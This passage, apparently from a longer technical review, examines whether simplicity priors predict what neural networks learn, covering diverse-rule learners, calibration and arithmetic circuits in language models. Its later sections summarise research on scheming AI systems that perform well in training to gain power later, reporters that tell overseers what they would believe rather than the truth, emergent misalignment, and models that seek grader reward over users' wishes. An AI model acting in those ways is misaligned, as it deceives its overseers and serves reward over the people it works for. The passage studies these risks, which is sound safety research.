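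To find the other cues, they trained the networks together and penalised similarity between their input gradients, which describe how small changes to each part of an image would alter a network's output. Two networks that respond to the same pixels have similar gradients, so the penalty pushed them towards different parts of the collage. With this penalty, each group of 32 networks included some that used each of the four pictures.

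The 2022 paper improved the method by also discouraging sensitivity to changes that natural images rarely show, such as a change in one isolated pixel. The method then needed only eight networks, along with further training and some combining of the best ones.

| Picture that predicts the label in the test | 32 ordinary networks (2021) | 32 diverse networks (2021) | 8 diverse networks, refined (2022) | Trained on that picture alone (2022) |
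|---|---|---|---|---|
| House number | 50.0% | 81.8% | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 69.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Vehicle | 50.1% | 61.1% | 68.5% | 68.6% |

Guessing would give 50%. The method finds the possible rules but doesn't choose between them. These figures are for the best network on each test, so getting them depends on someone knowing which picture matters.

Choosing can require little labelled data, though. In the same paper, Teney and colleagues applied the method to images of tissue that may contain tumours, and tested it on a hospital that had supplied no training data. The best network's accuracy there rose from 68.4% to 82.5%. The networks' accuracy on 1% of that hospital's images (fewer than 1,000) correlated at 0.9987 with their accuracy on the rest, so a small labelled sample would have been enough to select a good network.

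Lee, Yao and Finn reduce the number of labels further by choosing which images to label. Their network has several output layers, called heads, that share the rest of the network. Every head must fit the labelled training data, but training also pushes the heads' predictions on a separate set of unlabelled images towards statistical independence. They then obtain labels for the images on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets the most right. In the running example, one head might classify by colour and another by shape, and labelling one blue triangle would be enough to choose between them. In experiments where the shortcut fitted all the training data, their method did better with four labels than two standard retraining methods did with 128.

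The unlabelled images also add information, because they show which disagreements matter. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that the results depend heavily on these images. Lee's method worked best when the two cues agreed on half of them, while a rival method that rewards disagreement worked best when the cues never agreed. Each method could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the proportion of agreement differed from its best level. If the cues agree on all the unlabelled images, neither method can distinguish them.

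Switching from the best network design or pretraining to the second best could lower performance by up to 20 points. A diverse learner still has a simplicity bias, since it tends to find whichever alternative to the first rule its design makes easy to learn. Benoit and colleagues also saw no meaningful gain from more than two rules. That is unsurprising for their images joining a digit to a photograph, because these contain two cues by design, but two rules could not cover the four pictures in a collage.

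### Confidence when the cues conflict

Keeping several rules is useful only if the learner can act on its uncertainty, for example by asking a question or declining to answer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the designers want shape. Classifying a blue triangle by colour then has a 10% chance of being wrong, so asking is better if a mistake is more than ten times as bad as having to ask. A learner that assigned odds of 2¹⁸⁰ to 1 in favour of colour would never ask.

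If the learner can't ask which rule is intended, it has to pick one, and colour can be a reasonable choice even if it is only slightly more likely to be right. But a network that gives colour's answer a probability of 99.9% on blue triangles is calibrated only if designers with data like these want colour in 999 cases out of 1,000. If they want it in 51% of cases, colour is still the best guess, but 99.9% is far too confident. If shape turns out to be the intended rule, a learner that gave its answer 0.1% has a log loss of about 10 bits on the first blue triangle, compared with about one bit for a learner that gave it 49%.

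So overconfidence can be a fault even if the choice of rule is not. But a network that uses only colour must be as confident about a blue triangle as about a blue ellipse, because it responds only to the blue in both. Losses that limit the margin would lower its confidence on both alike. To be less confident about the triangle than the ellipse, it has to keep some use of shape, and training on matched images never penalises it for ignoring shape. An MDL learner has the same problem, since it keeps only one rule. The predictor that averages over all the rules does keep shape, but its overconfidence comes from the prior.

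Good calibration on familiar data doesn't rule this out. D'Amour and colleagues compared two networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, which differed only in the random seed for their final stage of training. The relation between confidence and accuracy was nearly the same in both networks for the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different for a fifth.

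Current language models show that a single model's confidence can leave many of its errors undetected. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) trained models to decline short factual questions when their confidence was low. This greatly reduced false answers, but on 36% of all questions the models were wrong and too confident for the method to detect the error. These are factual errors rather than conflicts between cues, but in both cases the confidence comes from the model that made the mistake.

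The willingness to abstain seems easier to teach. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) found that training a reasoning model on a single unanswerable problem changed when it declined to answer other problems, and that the effect disappeared when the problem's missing sentence was restored. But the question "what is the label of this blue triangle?" has no missing sentence, and a model has to know about a second rule before it can recognise that the answer is in doubt.

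## What this means for predicting learned algorithms

Some researchers use simplicity to predict what a network will learn before training. They argue that the network will learn algorithm A because A is the simplest algorithm that fits the training data. An algorithm here is a rule together with the steps that compute it, so two algorithms can give the same answers in different ways. People have used this argument to predict that networks will learn general methods instead of lists of answers, and that future AI systems will deceive their designers.

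### Four inputs

We can use the argument to predict whether a model will learn A only if we specify the description language, the alternative algorithms, and the training distribution, and have evidence that training selects algorithms by their length in that language. Changing any of these can reverse the prediction.

Suppose again that the training data contain 10,000 matched images, that the colour rule takes 20 bits to describe and the shape rule 200, and that training picks whichever rule gives the shortest total description. The prediction is that training picks the colour rule. Each row of the table changes one of these assumptions and keeps the others.

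| Input | Change | Predicted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Description language | Pretraining supplies a feature for shape, so the shape rule takes 15 bits | Shape |
| Rival rules | The brightness of one pixel also gives the label, and a rule that reads it takes 15 bits | Pixel |
| Training distribution | The designers add 17 mismatched images | Shape |
| What training selects | Training favours the cue with the larger scale, and the colours are faint | Shape |

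Each of these changes is plausible. Pretraining often supplies useful features, a stray pixel is easy to overlook, and in several of the experiments on scale and optimisers, the length of a rule mattered less than how strongly its cue appeared in the input. A forecast that leaves an input unstated may still come true, but it is hard to test because someone can choose the missing input afterwards to match the result.

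### Arithmetic by heuristics

Arithmetic is a good test of whether networks learn compact general algorithms or collections of rough rules, because the general algorithm is well known. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the internal workings of four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, as they answered questions such as "226 − 68 =". The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any working.

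To find the parts that mattered, the researchers ran a model on one question, replaced one component's output with its output on a different question, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. When they then replaced everything outside the important parts with its average activity, the remaining circuit kept 96% of the model's performance by their measure. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough for each operation.

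Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers, such as whether a number was even or fell within a certain range. One was active in subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the score of every number in that range. Many neurons each raise the right answer's score slightly, and none determines the answer alone. If one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers from 155 to 165, then only 158 has its score raised by all three.

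Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types of heuristic. Accuracy was 95% before they switched off any neurons. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered it by an average of 29 points on questions to which that type applied, and by less on other questions. In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics built up gradually during training, and removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage examined. So the researchers found no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics later replaced, unlike in the small networks that memorised modular sums and then switched to a general method.

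This result may be consistent with the simplicity prior, even though addition has a short program, because the general algorithm may take much more information to encode in the network than in Python. There are about 500,000 additions of two whole numbers with a total of at most 1,000, and listing the answers takes about 5 million bits. A few lines of Python can replace that list. But Llama3-8B reads each number up to 1,000 as a single unit, so its input does not separate the digits of "226". To use the method taught in schools, it would first need to store the digits of every number, which takes about 10,000 bits, and then carry from one column to the next within a fixed number of layers. Nikankin and colleagues say that models that read one digit at a time might give different results.

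Whether a simplicity prior favours the general algorithm also depends on the training data. Suppose that the general algorithm is 10,000 bits longer than the heuristics, and that the heuristics give the right answer a probability of 90%. The heuristics then need about 0.15 extra bits per sum, so the general algorithm gives the shorter total description after about 66,000 sums. If the heuristics give the right answer a probability of 99.9%, this takes about 7 million sums. Ordinary text contains many small, familiar sums, on which a few heuristics are probably almost perfect. A simplicity prior favours the general algorithm only if the data contain enough sums that the heuristics get wrong, or that they can get right only if many more heuristics are added.

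There is also little sign that the model was short of capacity. The 3,200 neurons for one operation together have about 39 million weights, or 0.5% of the model's total, and some of those weights are presumably also used for other operations.

Kantamneni and Tegmark later disputed this description of the mechanism in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They studied three models, including two that Nikankin and colleagues had examined. They found that the models represent a number partly as positions on several circles, like the hands of clocks that go round once every 2, 5, 10 or 100 units, and add two numbers by combining these positions, which is much closer to a general algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues knew of earlier evidence for such circular features and regarded them as one part of a more complicated mechanism.

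The two accounts may describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds whenever a total ends in 8 looks like a heuristic, but a complete set of such neurons, covering every last digit and every range of sizes, is nearly a method of addition. Nikankin and colleagues also chose the types of heuristic themselves, and they warn that people tend to impose their own categories on a model. If there is no sharp line between heuristics and a general algorithm, then the prediction "the network will learn the general algorithm" is too vague to be right or wrong. The models were still less reliable than the school method. When they made mistakes, plenty of relevant heuristics were active, but on average those heuristics supported the right answer slightly less than when the models answered correctly.

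### Simplicity arguments for scheming

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines the more worrying forecast that training could produce schemers, AI systems that perform well in training because they expect this to help them gain power later. Schemers do as well in training as honest systems, so which kind emerges depends on which has the simpler goal. Almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to scheme, and the simplest of these is probably simpler than "follow instructions honestly and helpfully".

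Carlsmith finds discussions of this argument "often problematically vague" about what simplicity is and how training selects for it. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who developed the argument, measures an algorithm's simplicity by how long it would be if rewritten in a language such as Python. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters a network uses to encode the algorithm, since these are limited during training.

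Carlsmith warns against another meaning of simplicity, "trivial simplicity", on which a hypothesis is simple just because it has a high prior probability. If any of a thousand townspeople could be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", so it takes less evidence to establish and is simpler in this sense. Occam's razor is the substantive claim that hypotheses that are simple by some independent measure are more probable. If "simple" only means "probable", calling schemers simple is just another way of calling them likely.

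The confusion is easy to make because "a schemer" covers so many algorithms. Suppose there are 1,024 possible schemers of 1,010 bits each and one honest system of 1,005 bits. Under the usual prior, training is 32 times as likely to produce some schemer as to produce the honest system, even though every schemer is longer. This argument relies on the number of schemers, and Carlsmith thinks it should be treated separately.

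To estimate how much simpler a schemer's goal could be, Carlsmith starts with the number of parameters needed to represent a concept such as honesty. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts this complex, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, then each takes about a million parameters at most. Leaving out honesty would therefore save at most about a millionth of the model's capacity. But a schemer still needs the concept, because it has to understand what its trainers want. The relevant quantity is therefore how many extra parameters the model needs to pursue a goal whose concept it already has.

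Hubinger sometimes describes this as a "pointer" to a place in the model's store of concepts. With 2⁵⁰ concepts, an efficient set of pointers needs no more than 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, the simplest schemer would need around 50 fewer parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, other things being equal, but that the difference may be very small.

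Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on how training selects for simplicity. Carlsmith's favoured explanation is that simpler algorithms leave more parameters free for other uses, which can improve performance. If so, saving 50 parameters out of a trillion hardly matters. But if the prior halves an algorithm's weight with each extra bit, being 50 bits simpler multiplies its odds by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Scheming could therefore be hardly more likely or almost certain, depending on how training selects, and there is very little evidence about that at this scale. Mingard and colleagues ran the best experiments on the prior that random weights imply, but they used functions of seven binary inputs. Carlsmith mentions earlier work by Mingard but has not studied it in depth.

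Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt that the strong prior applies to goals. If training selected very hard for simple goals, and the path it took didn't matter, it should produce a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal. That goal might be "maximise hydrogen", even if the system was trained only to collect gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction. Most people who worry about schemers seem to be sceptical too, since the goals in their usual examples resemble something the system was rewarded for.

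One common explanation for a simplicity bias is that simple hypotheses about the world tend to be true. A goal isn't a hypothesis about the world, so this explanation gives no reason to expect simple goals. Comparing goals by their simplicity also leaves out the reasoning a schemer has to do about when to cooperate and when to defect, which may take parameters of its own.

### Reporting knowledge or predicting beliefs

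Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) raised a similar worry about honest answers in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, published by the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, has learned to predict what the cameras will show. The designers use cases where people know the answer to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?"

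A reporter could learn to translate what the predictor represents about the diamond into an answer, or it could learn to predict what a person watching the cameras would believe and give that as its answer. The two methods give the same answer unless the person would be wrong. This happens if a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, which is when an honest answer matters most.

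The translator may well be longer than a model of human beliefs. As the predictor becomes more sophisticated, its concepts may resemble ours less and less, so translating them could take more and more bits. A model of human beliefs needn't grow in this way, and a predictor that has learned about people may already contain one. But a predictor might also represent the diamond in a way that takes only a short pointer to read, which would make the translator shorter. Which algorithm is shorter depends on what the predictor contains, because the predictor is part of the description language here.

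Mistakes in the labels make the translator even less likely to be learned. Suppose people answer 1% of the yes-or-no training questions wrongly because the cameras have fooled them. An algorithm that predicts human beliefs perfectly also reproduces these mistakes, while the translator needs about 0.081 extra bits per question to encode the labels. With 10,000 questions, the belief predictor has the shorter total description even if it is 800 bits longer than the translator. More data of the same kind increase its advantage. Similarly, in the skin-lesion network, the unwanted cue fitted the labels better than the intended one.

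Better labels can reverse the prediction. If the designers include cases where the cameras are misleading but someone checks the vault in person, the model of the camera-watcher gets those cases wrong. But a model of what the better-informed person would believe still fits the labels, and it will fail wherever that person is fooled.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for any plausible way a training method could fail, and reject the method if they find one. Their argument is sound for that purpose, because it only has to show that the belief predictor might be simpler. They don't forecast that a real system will learn to predict beliefs. Estimating how likely that is would require measuring the lengths of the two algorithms in an actual model.

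### A general disposition that costs less than a narrow one

Some experiments on emergent misalignment do measure the two solutions. In emergent misalignment, a language model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of harmful material, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The training data contain only the narrow subject, so "be harmful" and "be harmful about this subject" fit them equally well.

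Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn the narrow version. They trained it on bad medical advice while penalising changes in its answers on other subjects. The general solution reached a lower training loss than this narrow one for a weight change of the same norm. Its loss also rose less when the researchers disturbed the weights at random, which suggests that training does not have to set them as precisely. Finally, it had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text, a sign that the general disposition corresponds to something pretraining had already made important.

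A description-length account gives the same order if the language is suitable. If pretraining has supplied a concept of harmful advice, the general rule needs only a pointer to that concept, while the narrow rule needs the same pointer and a condition about medicine. The shorter rule here is also the broader one, so a preference for simplicity extends the damage to subjects that the fine-tuning data never mention. The order would reverse in a language that had "bad medical advice" built in and no general concept of harm.

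The penalty that produced the narrow solution supplied information about other subjects, much as a blue triangle does about colour and shape. Adjusting the training procedure alone may not be enough to produce that solution. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a test of 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one subject. None of them improved behaviour on other subjects without raising the training loss. We would expect this if the narrow solution is more complex, but a test on one model and one subject can't rule out that another schedule would find it.

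These results are stronger than the arguments about schemers because researchers found both solutions in a real network and measured them in the same units. But they took the measurements after emergent misalignment had been discovered, and experts in a preregistered survey had failed to predict it. One could easily have argued that the narrow rule was simpler because it changed the model less. A fair test would measure both solutions for a new kind of training material before running the ordinary fine-tuning.

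### Varied training and seeking reward

The last forecast concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. A model can earn reward by doing each task well, or by reasoning about what the grader will reward and supplying it. The post *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes a model more likely to seek reward. Apollo Research's later *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make some traits more common during such training.

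The reason need not involve description length. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the Price equation, a result from evolutionary biology, for this kind of training. In its simplest form, the equation relates the change in a trait's frequency to how strongly the trait is associated with success. Suppose a model mentions its grader in 20% of its answers, and 60% of those answers earn a reward, compared with 50% of the others. If training scaled each answer's probability in proportion to its expected reward, the trait would rise to about 23% in the next round. It would spread even if mentioning the grader did nothing to earn the reward but accompanied something that did. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, and their estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language models trained this way.

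A strategy's length can still matter by affecting its starting probability. In the example, the odds of the trait grow by a factor of 1.2 each round. A trait that starts at odds of one to a million would reach even odds after about 76 rounds if its advantage held, so each extra bit of initial rarity adds only about four rounds. But the trait has to appear in the model's answers before training can reward it. *Geodesic's toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* makes this point about "rich-get-richer" training, where the result can depend on which strategies a model happens to explore early.

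The toy model in *Physics of RL* shows how the variety of training environments can affect whether reward-seeking wins. It divides a model's attempts into those that reason about reward and those that rely on skills specific to the environment. Each approach has a current level of skill and a rate at which practice improves it, and practice in one environment can carry over to others. In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts out more skilled and the environment-specific skills don't catch up too fast, or if it learns much faster. With more environments, a strategy that carries over accumulates more practice. The post finds that more environments can offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking, and that the boundary between reward-seeking winning and losing is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

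Varied training environments favour general strategies even if the total amount of training is fixed. With 1,000 rounds of practice in one environment, the skill specific to that environment gets all 1,000. If the rounds are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local skill gets only 10, while a strategy that transfers perfectly still benefits from all 1,000. Variety also favours general strategies on a description-length account. If each environment needs its own 100-bit trick and one general strategy takes 2,000 bits, the general strategy is shorter than the combined tricks once there are more than 20 environments. More varied sentences favoured the hierarchical grammar for a similar reason.

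The forecast's weak point is that the toy model compares reward-seeking only with local skills, so it can't show that variety favours reward-seeking over other general strategies. "Do what the user meant" also works across environments, and a reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic does too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* accepts that reward-seeking is plausible because the goal is simple and needs no extra reasoning about means and ends, but argues that several related goals are plausible for the same two reasons. Predicting reward-seeking in particular requires showing that it earns more reward than these rivals or starts out more common. It might earn more where graders reward the wrong thing, because a model that follows the user's intention loses reward there.

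*Physics of RL* assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as direct skills. It also makes an assumption it calls "probably pretty unrealistic", that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that reasons about reward. As a remedy, it suggests building small language-model experiments in which researchers can measure these quantities.

Some direct evidence suggests that training can increase reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later versions more often chose the behavior the grader favored. This method separates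 two motives that ordinary training data don't distinguish. But later versions had also been trained for longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more varied environments. A direct test would keep the amount of training fixed and change the number of environments.

### The defence of simplicity arguments

Defenders of the simplicity prior can reply that these objections are too demanding. When two algorithms fit the training data equally well, a forecaster needs some prior to choose between them, and one who rejects simplicity will use another, usually without stating it. The experiments support simplicity more than they support any other single candidate. In any ordinary language, a procedure for adding is shorter than a list of 500,000 sums. Carlsmith, who doubts that simplicity is objective, grants that different measures of it often seem to agree.

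The reply is strongest on changes in the data. An algorithm's length depends on the language, but the number of bits needed to encode the labels depends only on the algorithm's predictions. So adding a mismatched image raises the total for colour relative to shape in every language, and adding a mistaken label favours the algorithm that predicts mistakes. A forecaster can therefore tell which algorithm a change in the data favours without knowing the length of either. Predictions of this kind have done well. Networks abandoned the colour cue sooner when it was less reliable, as Marty and colleagues predicted, and networks that had learned modular addition went back to memorising when Varma and colleagues gave them too little data.

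Even these predictions assume that training responds to total description length, and the linear model that kept its shortcut despite a hundred exceptions shows that it sometimes doesn't. The reply also supports some forecasts much more than others. The claim that varied training favours general strategies over local ones is about a change in the data, so it can hold even if we know little about description lengths. The reply gives the same support to one part of the argument about belief-predicting reporters, the claim that mistaken labels favour them. It gives hardly any to the simplicity argument for scheming, because the goals being compared all fit the training data and their description lengths may differ by 50 bits or fewer.
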